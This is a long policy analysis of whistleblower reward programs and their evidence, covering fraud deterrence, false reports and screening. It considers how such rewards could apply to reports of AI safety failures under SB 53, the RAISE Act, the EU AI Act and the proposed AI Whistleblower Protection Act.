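Both figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers had no data on individual earnings, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. This measure misses even a large pay cut if the person doesn't move house. The expected reward is an average of a few very large payments and many zeros. In Leder-Luis's data, only 36 percent of health-care suits recovered anything, and the median payment to a whistleblower was $250,000. Relators also wait an average of four years for their money, and nearly half of those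 who had complained internally said they soon lost or quit their jobs.

### Deterrence

Preventing fraud is better than recovering the money afterward. Leder-Luis, in a paper published in final form in September 2025, measured how much whistleblower cases deter fraud against Medicare, the American health insurance program for people over 65 and disabled people. He chose four groups of large, successful cases involving hundreds of defendants. His slides list them as cases about unnecessary hospital admissions, a spinal procedure called kyphoplasty, Botox, and extra payments for unusually costly patients.

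For each group, he estimated how much Medicare would have spent on that kind of care if nobody had sued. Spending on a fraudulent treatment often rises sharply, in a pattern that no honest treatment follows at the same time. He therefore looked for other kinds of care whose spending had grown in the same way in other years, shifted their data to line up with the fraudulent treatment's, and combined them into an artificial comparison. After the first suit, actual spending fell below the comparison. He added up the gap over five years and subtracted any increase in spending on substitute treatments.

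The savings came to $18.9 billion, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. The suits evidently affected many providers who weren't defendants but had been billing in the same way. One or two of the four groups probably account for most of the savings, because Medicare was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a month on the extra payments for costly patients and only a few million on Botox.

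The method assumes that, without the whistleblower, spending on the fraudulent treatment would have followed the same path as spending on the comparison treatments. If Medicare tightened its own payment rules after a scandal, the estimate would wrongly include those savings in the whistleblower's effect. Some of the spending that disappeared might also have paid for care patients needed, although Leder-Luis studied patients' health in the kyphoplasty cases and found no sign of harm.

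These four groups account for about 7 percent of the money from health-care whistleblower settlements. He picked them because they were large and successful, so the ten-to-one ratio isn't typical of all suits. More importantly, he compares outcomes with these suits to outcomes without them, and says he doesn't estimate what would happen without a reward law. Some of the whistleblowers might have come forward without a reward. He does show that a successful report can be worth far more than the settlement. He also puts federal spending on enforcement at less than $108.5 million in 2018, when whistleblowers' suits recovered $2.1 billion.

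It is harder to measure whether the SEC's program deters fraud, because the Dodd-Frank Act applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) addressed this problem by comparing two groups of companies. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough to cover financial fraud. If such a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, an employee who exposed false accounts could seek a reward from that state. Companies in those funds therefore already faced this threat when the SEC's program began in 2011, while for other companies it was new.

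Berger and Lee measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, which uses a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is that someone has manipulated them. After 2011, that risk fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies compared with the others. It also fell by 11.5 percent when companies first became subject to the state laws, and by more where whistleblowers could earn more. Using a rough estimate that 11 percent of large listed companies commit fraud, they calculate that the SEC's program prevents fraud at 1.9 percent of large listed companies.

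An F-score is only a warning sign of fraud, so companies might have improved their scores without becoming more honest. Dodd-Frank also combined awards with legal protection and a new office to handle tips, so the drop after 2011 can't be due to the money alone. The state results help show whether the money mattered, because they link the size of the effect to the size of the incentive. Berger and Lee didn't estimate what the program costs companies.

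### Penalties and delays

Paying for more reports would achieve little if whistleblowers mostly told investigators what they already knew. Call, Martin and colleagues examined this in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, using cases that the SEC and the Justice Department had brought over misleading accounts. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the cases involved 1,133 companies between 1978 and 2012, and 145 of those companies had at least one whistleblower.

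When a whistleblower took part, companies and their employees paid higher penalties, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and regulators started proceedings sooner. A 2014 draft of the study estimated the difference in penalties at about $90 million for companies and more than $50 million for executives, according to the law firm Mintz (2014). These amounts are rough, since summaries of successive drafts put the total added penalties at between $16 billion and $21 billion.

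The draft also found that cases with a whistleblower lasted ten months longer, even though regulators started them sooner. According to JD Supra, the researchers explain that whistleblowers not only show investigators how the violation worked but also bring new information, which investigators then have to check.

Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward when a fraud is large, in which case penalties would have been higher anyway. The researchers adjusted for the number and type of violations, but they couldn't adjust for everything that makes a case serious. They also measured the effect of reports rather than rewards. Compliance Week's *Study* notes that whistleblowers increased penalties by 30 percent and nearly doubled prison terms even before the SEC offered large awards. Most people in this sample came forward without any prospect of such an award, and people who report for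 money may bring better or worse information.

### Money and conscience

Paying people for something they would do out of conscience can make them less willing to do it, an effect economists call crowding out. An employee who sees reporting as a duty may dislike looking like an informer who did it for the money, and her colleagues may think less of her.

In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked employees how they would react to fraud at work under different combinations of rewards, legal duties and protection. People who found the misconduct deeply offensive needed little incentive to report it, and a small reward could even discourage them from reporting. People who felt less strongly were more likely to need a substantial payment.

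Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found less reason to worry in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment in which participants could report misconduct that helped their firm and hurt the public. Rewards clearly increased reporting and did little to weaken participants' desire for social approval. The prospect of public judgment made participants more likely to report when the public understood the harm, and less likely when it didn't.

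Other experiments haven't settled the question. According to Beri and Baker, Wallmeier's 2023 review concludes that rewards make people more likely to report, but that the results on crowding out conflict. Dey and colleagues cite two studies that also found a positive effect of incentives, one with internal auditors whose employers offered the money and one with business students.

A reward can also affect when people report. When Scheetz and Wall gave office workers and managers a hypothetical fraud, those who knew about the Dodd-Frank awards seemed more inclined to wait. Interviews suggested this was because some participants thought their eligibility for an award depended on the size of the fraud, which would give them a reason to let it grow. Eligibility actually depends on the sanctions, but these participants remained confused even after reading the rule.

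Nobody in these experiments risked a career, and the rewards were tiny compared with an SEC award. The experiments are good evidence of which motives interact, but not of how a safety engineer would weigh several million dollars against her job.

Interviews with actual whistleblowers involve real stakes but have no comparison group. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had reported drug companies, mostly for moral reasons. According to Dey and colleagues, nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and few had set out to sue. They sued because of how the company responded. Beri and Baker note that 13 of the 26 had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Bankhead (2010) reports that many of those who received money felt it didn't make up for what they had sacrificed.

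The reward probably wasn't why most of these whistleblowers first spoke up. It may have mattered more after the company ignored them, because lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds are paid only if there is a reward. This kind of incentive could work without changing anyone's motives, by letting people who already want to report afford to do so.

### The 30 cases

Beri and Baker's 2026 dataset covers a wider range of misconduct than the fraud studies. About a fifth of its cases concern safety violations, and slightly more concern fraud. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker drew them from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each one.

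Almost all of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third also bore a grudge. Only eight, or 27 percent, had a financial motive. Of these, five hoped for money from outside, such as a share of a qui tam recovery, and five expected money from their own organisation, as an auditor might for finding a problem, with two in both groups. The researchers think money might have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff.

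These figures provide little evidence about what rewards do, because Beri and Baker count only four whistleblowers who used a legal route that could have paid them. One of the four filed a retaliation claim, which offers compensation rather than a reward. Only the other three sought a reward, and two of them won.

The dataset is more useful for showing what discourages people from reporting. Most of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 43 percent had feared it beforehand. At least 47 percent faced social pressure not to report, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on what they said. A reward can make up for some of the retaliation and perhaps some of the social pressure. It does nothing for someone who expects the authority to ignore her, because she would expect no penalty and therefore no award. An agency might therefore get more reports by hiring investigators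 than by raising the percentage of penalties it pays as awards.

The sample contains only famous successes, so it leaves out people whom nobody believed and most of those who settled quietly. The researchers suspect that this bias explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Fame may also distort the figures on motives, since reporters like a principled hero. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. Even if the sample were representative, it has only 30 people, so if eight have a financial motive, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 14 to 44 percent.

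### Which findings could carry over to AI safety

The findings about insiders should carry over best to AI. Dyck and colleagues estimated that people without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, and the gap is probably larger in AI, where an outsider often has no accounts or bills to examine. There is also no obvious reason AI staff would ignore money when nurses, pharmacists and accountants don't. But the amounts won't transfer, because the expected reward of $140,000 in Dey and colleagues' study was nearly three years' pay for a typical employee of a listed American company and would mean much less to a well-paid AI researcher.

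The results on deterrence depend more heavily on fraud being measurable in money. Leder-Luis could follow the effect of a suit month by month because Medicare records what it pays for each kind of care, and Berger and Lee could score companies' published accounts for signs of fraud. Nobody has a comparable record of the safety tests that developers leave out of their reports, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison. Researchers might therefore never be able to show whether an AI reward works.

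Managers who fear a whistleblower may also react differently at AI developers than at listed companies. A listed company has to keep accounts, so the easiest way to reduce the risk is to keep them accurate. An AI developer that worries about leaks could run fewer tests for dangerous capabilities or show the results to fewer employees, in which case a reward would make safety information scarcer. The law on ship pollution avoids this problem by requiring ships to keep records as well as punishing false entries. An AI law would need to do the same before we could expect the kind of deterrence that Berger and Lee found.

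Health care also has a fairly clear test for fraud. Leder-Luis and Malani, in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, define it as any mismatch between the care a patient's insurer covers, the care the provider gives and the care the provider bills for. A hospital employee with access to the files can often check all three. The employee in the withheld-test case knows that a result is missing, but she may not know whether any law required the company to publish it. Beri and Baker expect this problem to be common, for example when someone must judge whether a system is high-risk before the company has released it. If AI staff can't tell what counts as a violation, a larger reward could bring in more honest mistakes than the Medicare evidence suggests.

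The formula for paying relators also fits AI badly. Leder-Luis points out that a relator's share depends on the fraud already committed, although much of her suit's value comes from the fraud it prevents. Someone who stops a small fraud that would have gone on for decades gets very little. He suggests basing part of the payment on later savings, which an economist can at least estimate from Medicare's records. In the withheld-test case, nobody has been harmed yet, so almost all of the report's value comes from prevention, and no one could calculate that value from government spending.

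The evidence on conscience could support arguments both for and against paying AI employees to report. Many of them would probably find hidden evidence of a biological danger more offensive than an inflated bill. If they react like the employees in Feldman and Lobel's study, protection might be enough for them, and a token payment could be worse than none. But Butler and colleagues found that social judgment discourages reporting when the public doesn't understand the harm, and few people could say what an omitted capability test means. An employee who expects her colleagues to call her disloyal and the public not to care may need the money more than someone who reports a fraud that everybody understands.

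## False, late and opportunistic reports, and how they are screened

Rewards can attract baseless reports and tempt people with real information to delay reporting it. Agencies have rules against both, but some of these rules don't cover the behaviour they are meant to stop.

### Mass filing and frivolous claims

Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before, according to the SEC. Tips from everyone else rose from roughly 10,000 to 15,000, much faster than the published total. Staff can presumably set aside a familiar sender's reports quickly, so these tips take far less time to handle than the same number from strangers.

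The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But the rule doesn't cover someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award. The perjury declaration on the tip form does little to deter such people either, because a confused or obsessive person may believe everything they write.

The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* claims there is no evidence that rewards lead people to file false reports. The SEC's annual report doesn't say how many tips turned out to be false, so the claim is hard to check for the largest program.

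### Waiting for a bigger award, and taking part

Since an award is a share of the sanction, a whistleblower can gain by waiting to report while a violation grows. The SEC cut eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025. It wants early reports because evidence gets harder to find and legal deadlines for bringing a case can pass.

Reducing awards for late reports can't fully remove the incentive to wait, because the law guarantees an eligible whistleblower at least 10 percent of the sanction. Suppose an employee could report a fraud now and receive 30 percent of a $20 million sanction, or $6 million. If she waits until the sanction would be $80 million and the SEC cuts her share to the minimum, she receives $8 million. At those percentages, she gains by waiting whenever the sanction more than triples. The risk of losing the whole award probably deters her more than the smaller share does, since a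 colleague may report first or investigators may question her before she comes forward. A program for AI could drop the guaranteed minimum for anyone whose delay left the public in danger.

People who took part in the misconduct or profited from it often know the most about it, so the SEC pays them too, though it reduced four such awards in fiscal 2025. "We pay whistleblowers to have culpability", the head of its program said in 2021, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Paying for information*. When it calculates an award, the SEC excludes any money that the whistleblower herself has to pay, and any that her company owes mainly because of something she planned. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), is stricter. Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) lists taxpayers who took part in the evasion among the people HMRC won't pay.

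Strictly excluding participants in the wrongdoing from rewards also loses some deterrence, because people are less likely to break the law together if any of them could profit by reporting the others. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on price-fixing by Bigoni and colleagues. When the first cartel member to report received a reward from the others' fines, reporting became very common and the cartels broke up. At an AI developer, an engineer who deleted a test result on her manager's orders has helped hide it, but she may be the only witness to the order.

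### Weak lawsuits

Most qui tam suits that the government declines to join probably recover nothing. Leder-Luis's 36 percent success rate for health-care suits covers both joined and declined suits. If the government joined between a fifth and a quarter of them and nearly all of those recovered money, only one in seven to one in five of the declined suits did. This estimate is rough, and the true share would be higher if many joined suits failed.

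Even a suit that fails can be expensive for the defendant. For example, a company might have to spend $3 million to defend a case through trial, where the relator has a 5 percent chance of winning $10 million. Fighting the case would cost the company $3.5 million on average, so it would be rational to settle for less than that, even though the company would almost certainly win. Settlements are therefore weaker evidence of fraud than they seem, and this applies to the small rise in settlements that Dey and colleagues found after courts made qui tam suits more lucrative.

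The False Claims Act lets a court order a relator who sued without the government to pay the defendant's legal costs, but only if her claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or mainly meant to harass. Lawyers probably do more to screen out weak cases, because a lawyer who works for a share of the proceeds loses money on them.

Critics also worry about professional relators who file one suit after another. David Engstrom examined more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. Buccirossi and colleagues report that he rejected the claim that a few repeat plaintiffs dominate, and found that specialised law firms helped uncover larger frauds. Most false claims are hard to see without inside knowledge, which limits professionals. The patent-marking law lacked this limit because anyone could read a patent number on a cup lid, and an AI law that let private people sue over a missing web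 page would lack it too.

### When lying pays

Buccirossi and colleagues worked out when a reward would lead an employee to report a guilty firm but not an innocent one. In their basic model, the employee knows whether the firm broke the law. If she reports it, she receives a reward *R* if the court convicts the firm and pays a penalty *f* for false reporting if the court acquits it. The court convicts an innocent firm with probability *p* and acquits a guilty one with probability *n*, both below one half.

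Reporting a guilty firm pays if (1 − *n*)*R* is greater than *nf*. Lying about an innocent one pays if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. A good program makes the first statement true and the second false, which requires

*p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ *f*/*R* < (1 − *n*)/*n*.

Suppose the court convicts 10 percent of innocent firms and acquits 20 percent of guilty ones. The penalty must then be at least a ninth of the reward and less than four times the reward. If the reward is $4.5 million, as in one version of the withheld-test case, the penalty for lying must be at least $500,000. Many employees couldn't pay that, so the researchers conclude that large rewards need criminal penalties for people who invent evidence.

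Retaliation raises the reward an honest employee needs, because she suffers it even when she is right. The table uses her expected loss of $540,000 from the earlier example, and assumes that the penalty for lying is $1 million and that the court makes both kinds of error equally often.

| Court's error rate | Reporting the truth pays if the reward is above | Lying pays if the reward is above |
|---|---|---|
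| 10% | $0.71 million | $14.4 million |
| 25% | $1.05 million | $5.16 million |
| 40% | $1.57 million | $2.85 million |

If courts have a 10 percent error rate, lawmakers could set almost any plausible reward without making lies profitable. As the error rate approaches 50 percent, the range of safe rewards disappears. Demanding stronger proof doesn't solve this, because courts then convict fewer innocent firms but acquit more guilty ones, and honest employees may stop reporting. Only making courts more accurate reduces both kinds of error.

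The model is unrealistic in two important ways. In it, every report goes to trial, whereas real agencies drop most tips without testing them in court, so a liar seldom faces the penalty. It also assumes the employee knows the truth. In practice, a severe penalty might deter an honest person who is only 70 percent sure, even if the law punishes only deliberate lies, because she can't be certain a court would believe she meant well.

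### Britain rejects rewards, then reconsiders

In 2013 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), visited the United States to study its new reward programs. Their note for a parliamentary committee, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), rejected similar rewards in Britain. The regulators worried that rewards might attract malicious or speculative reports, that someone might lure colleagues into insider trading to report them, and that defence lawyers could attack the credibility of a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. They also thought a scheme would be expensive to run and would pay professionals for doing their duty. They said the American agencies had not seen a significant increase in the number or quality of reports.

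Buccirossi and colleagues object that the regulators ignored existing evidence, such as the study by Dyck and colleagues. Spagnolo and Nyrerod argue more broadly, in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, that important institutions have criticised rewards without empirical support. The regulators have a partial defence, because Dyck and colleagues' evidence on rewards concerned the False Claims Act, and the SEC's program was only about three years old. But such a short record couldn't support the note's firm conclusion that rewards would not encourage whistleblowing, and most later research points the other way.

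According to the note, fewer than 1 percent of whistleblowing cases at the two regulators led to a fine, and most led to closer supervision instead. If rewards depended on fines, nearly all of those whistleblowers would get nothing, including those whose reports were useful. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it usually responded to reports by making companies fix their tests.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has since started a more generous reward scheme. It can pay up to 30 percent of the tax collected when the sum is at least £1.5 million, though payment remains discretionary, according to Legal 500's *Long Anticipated Whistleblower Incentive Reforms Subject To Consultation* (2026). Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* (2026) warns of opportunistic reports and strain on staff. Even under the older scheme, HMRC received more than 160,000 reports of suspected tax fraud in 2024–25,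 according to the same article, and paid informants about £850,000, or about £5 per report.

In July 2026 the lawyer Jonathan Fisher argued in an official review that careful design could answer the FCA's concerns about malicious reports and paid witnesses (Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, *Fraud in the Digital Age*, 2026), according to the National Law Review's *Whistleblower bounties*. He also cited a poll in which 70 percent of British adults supported rewards for exposing serious economic crime. On October 12 the government opened a consultation on rewards from the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes large frauds (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). Responses are due by January 8, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026). Even the FCA's chief executive is now "not in principle opposed"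 to rewards, according to Linklaters' *A price on information*.

One question in the consultation is whether knowingly making a false report under the scheme should be a crime, the penalty required in Buccirossi and colleagues' model. But the scheme would cover only economic crime. The National Law Review commentary expresses the hope that ministers won't extend it to matters such as health and safety, on the grounds that this would "open the floodgates". Most reports about dangerous AI models would be covered only if the scheme were extended in this way.

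### Rewards and internal reporting

The FCA and PRA also feared that rewards would undermine firms' own reporting systems, and according to the National Law Review commentary, a large payment will outweigh employees' loyalty. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards didn't reduce internal reporting, which is evidence against this concern, at least for American employees who went on to sue. The SEC's rules may help too, since they favour whistleblowers who also report internally.

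Buccirossi and colleagues worry instead that if the company's leaders are guilty, an internal report warns them in time to buy the employee's silence, perhaps with a promotion. Suppose her evidence has an 80 percent chance of leading to a $15 million sanction, and the award is 30 percent of the sanction. The company expects to lose $12 million, while she expects to receive $3.6 million. Any secret payment between those amounts leaves both better off. Because the award is only a fraction of the sanction, the company can outbid it unless the deal carries a large enough cost or risk.

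They conclude that the law shouldn't require employees to report internally first, which seems right. They also advise against making internal reporting easier, which is much less convincing for AI, because their argument assumes that top managers committed the violation. If the managers haven't seen a dangerous test result, telling them may be the fastest way to stop a launch.

### Why AI reports are harder to check

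Tests of AI models often have ambiguous results. Suppose that in the withheld test, 20 untrained volunteers attempted a biology task with the model's help and another 20 attempted it with only the internet. Nine people in the first group succeeded, and five in the second. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in six. The employee and her manager could honestly disagree about whether this result was a warning or noise.

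A reporting rule could require a worker only to describe a test accurately and explain why she thinks the company should have disclosed it. British law currently requires more, because a worker who reports to a regulator must believe that her allegation is "substantially true". HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) says the consultation asks whether to remove that condition, and whether the list of wrongdoing that workers can report adequately covers AI risks. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends protecting a report if a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe it, which would better suit a report about an ambiguous test.

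The evidence may be dangerous. A full account of the withheld test could include the prompts that got past the model's refusals, the model's advice about biological weapons, and trade secrets about how the company trains its models. An office that collected such files through an ordinary web form would be an attractive target for hackers. It could instead ask only for the test's name, its date and where the company keeps the results, then use its legal powers to get the file. But staff would then have less information when deciding which reports deserve attention.

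An employee could also create the failure she reports. A tester chooses the prompts and how many times to try them, so she may eventually get one alarming answer from a fairly safe model. She could even train a copy of the model on dangerous material and present its answers as those of the released version. This is close to the entrapment that the British regulators feared, and Google has a similar reason for not paying programmers for flaws in their own software.

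Investigators can guard against faked failures by keeping the original logs and having someone else repeat the test on the released model. Rewarding employees for exposing concealment also leaves less room for fraud than rewarding them for finding failures, because an employee can't easily fake her managers' decision to leave out a result. She could still run an unauthorised test, tell nobody, and then accuse the company of hiding the result. To prevent this, the program could require evidence that someone responsible for the safety report had seen the result, but managers might then avoid looking at bad results.

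### Where AI employees can report

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Ganz and Koch, who advised on it, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through her office's secure portal, which, like the AI Office's channel, is not a reward program.

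The attorney general can act only if a company has broken a law she can enforce. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, her office has cited existing laws on data security and computer hacking, and its general civil powers. None of these obviously covers the withheld test. New York's RAISE Act will fit better when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, because it requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents.

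Offices like these need technical staff, or quick access to them, as Ganz and Koch recommend. For the withheld test, the office would need someone to read the test code and judge whether the comparison was fair, a biologist to tell useful advice from nonsense, and a lawyer to decide whether the company had a duty to publish the result. Many of the best outside experts have worked for AI developers, so the office would have to check for conflicts of interest.

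Ganz and Koch also want deadlines for the office's replies. They think the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act. The EU's whistleblowing directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. But an office can meet such deadlines only if it can keep up with the reports it receives.

### How false reports swamp a small office

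In a hypothetical example, an office has four investigators who can each spend 1,600 hours a year on reports. Reading a report and making a first decision takes four hours of investigator time, and checking it properly takes another 40. The first reading passes 90 percent of true reports and 20 percent of false ones.

At first the office receives 400 reports a year, of which 14 percent, or 56, are true. That percentage comes from the FCA, which took significant action on that share of the whistleblowing reports it closed between April and June 2026, according to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026). It is only a stand-in, because some of the other reports may also have been true. After the government announces a reward, true reports rise to 80, but the total rises to 2,000.

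| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 400 | 2,000 |
| True reports | 56 | 80 |
| Reports that pass the first reading | 119 | 456 |
| Hours needed | 6,370 | 26,240 |
| Hours available | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| True reports fully checked | 50 | 18 |

The reward brings in 24 more true reports, but the office fully checks 32 fewer because it can complete only about a quarter of its work. It would need more than 16 investigators to keep up.

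If two people had sent 1,200 of the false reports, the office could group those reports and set them aside, with a small risk of discarding a true one. The same four investigators would then fully check about 39 true reports, which is a large improvement for little work but still fewer than before the reward. AI makes this problem worse, because a language model can write a detailed safety complaint as easily as a false bug report, and the sender can use many names.

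Confidential expert advice could prevent some mistaken reports before they reach the office. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The insider and the service choose the experts together. The employee in the withheld-test case might ask whether nine successes against five is worrying in a test of 40 people. An expert could tell her that the difference alone is weak evidence, or explain what other results would make it serious.

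The expert can't verify her account without seeing the test, and a person who sends thousands of complaints is unlikely to ask for advice first. Advice also takes time, and under the False Claims Act, a colleague who sues while she waits could take the whole reward. To encourage careful reports, a program should let her register the date of her concern before she consults anyone.

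## Which AI safety failures could trigger a payment

A reward paid out of a sanction depends on six conditions: a rule exists, a company breaks it, someone knows about the breach, there is proof, an authority acts on the report, and the authority collects money. If any condition is not met, the whistleblower gets nothing, however dangerous the failure was.

In the withheld-test case someone does know, so the employee's chances depend on the other five conditions. If a rule clearly applies, she might estimate an 80 percent chance that the omission broke it, a 70 percent chance that she can prove this, a 40 percent chance that the authority then takes the case, and a 90 percent chance that it collects a fine. Multiplying these gives about 20 percent, which matches the one-in-five chance in the earlier calculation. If no rule applies, her chance is zero however good her evidence is.

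### The fines in existing AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the results of their tests for catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and keep technical records that the European Commission's AI Office can demand.

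| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | 10–30% of the maximum | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish test summaries, report serious incidents, don't mislead the public about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | $100,000–300,000 | Yes, for employees who work on the most serious risks |
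| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, make no false statements | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $100,000–300,000, then $300,000–900,000 | Only under the state's general whistleblower law |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, keep records, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1.5–4.5 million on a €15 million fine | Yes, under the EU whistleblowing directive |

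None of these laws pays a reward. The fifth column shows what an SEC-style share would be worth if a legislature added one. In California, even the largest share would be less than the $540,000 that reporting cost the employee on average in the earlier example.

An SEC-style program wouldn't pay a whistleblower for reporting a single violation of California's law, because the SEC requires sanctions of more than $1 million and California's maximum fine for one violation is exactly $1 million. The attorney general might argue that a developer that left out a test broke three duties: to publish the result, to avoid misleading the public and to follow its framework. Three maximum fines would total $3 million, and the award would be between $300,000 and $900,000. But a court might decide that one omission is one violation. A state that wanted to reward these reports would need a much lower threshold,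 or no threshold, as in the law on ship pollution.

A whistleblower program modeled on the SEC's would pay no rewards under Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, unless the fines in a case could total more than $1 million.

European fines could be much larger. For a developer with €10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3 percent would be €300 million, and a 10 to 30 percent share of that would be €30 million to €90 million. The Commission has only been able to fine these developers since August 2026, so nobody knows how close to the maximum its fines will be.

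### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect workers who report a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI; a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security; or a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. A worker who reasonably believes her report would be protected even if she turned out to be wrong.

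The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have been interpreting it for about three decades. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect it to exclude fears about highly speculative future harms. An engineer who worries that AI might one day escape human control would probably have no protection, but one who reports the specific help a particular model gave in a particular test has a much better claim.

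The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect them if they report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, but not if they go to a journalist.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the employer's decision, not that it was the main reason. If the department hasn't decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her lawyer's fees. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

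A worker could easily misread the deadlines. The bill lets her sue up to six years after the retaliation or three years after learning the key facts, but never after ten years. It doesn't specify whether the earlier or the later of the first two dates counts. These limits apply only to the lawsuit. She must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and for that the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that gives workers 90 days. If she waited a year because she had heard about the six-year limit, she might lose the chance to sue.

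The bill creates only one new duty, not to retaliate, and imposes no fine that the government could use to pay an award. The National Whistleblower Center's explanation is that awards usually come with industry-wide standards. That fits the SEC and vehicle-safety programs, but it fits the False Claims Act less well because that law protects the government's money regardless of the defendant's industry.

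### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to pass the bill but propose many changes. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. A worker would have to address both the danger and the company's response to it, and the company could cite any response, however weak, to argue that she isn't protected.

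They probably overstate the burden, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but wrongly believes that the response was inadequate. But the phrase would still be a problem in the withheld-test case, where the developer could say that it had added a filter after the test and that the employee, who didn't work on filters, had no reasonable basis for doubting it. Removing the phrase would let her report the danger without having to assess the filter.

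They also want to protect reports of violations of state AI laws. Under the current text, an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would have federal protection only if the facts also showed a federal violation, a danger or a security lapse.

Another amendment would protect outside evaluators by covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Developers often give evaluators access through a partnership rather than a paid contract, so the evaluators have no employment relationship with the developer. The bill does seem to stop an evaluator's own firm from punishing her, because it covers reports about any company's violation. But the developer could cut off her access or press her firm to take her off the project.

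The amendments also deal with what AI staff stand to lose:

- Double back pay would expressly include equity. Self-reported figures put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. If a court doubled only the salary, she would get back roughly what she had actually lost, and the doubling would punish nobody.
- A worker on a visa could keep her right to work in the United States for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending.
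- Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- Workers could go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

None of this is a reward, although Gitau and colleagues come close to proposing one. They suggest letting a whistleblower's equity vest early, and they compare this incentive to the SEC's whistleblower program.

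They would also fine companies up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $200 million for punishing a whistleblower, 200 times California's maximum for misleading the public about a catastrophic risk. They don't propose giving the whistleblower a share of this fine. Doing so would be a poor way to reward reporting, because a worker would profit from her report only if her employer retaliated.

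### Why the bill hasn't passed

Bullock and Arnold thought in June 2025 that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, since it had sponsors from both parties and little industry opposition. But it went to the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which Bill Cassidy chairs, while Senator Chuck Grassley chairs a different committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill.

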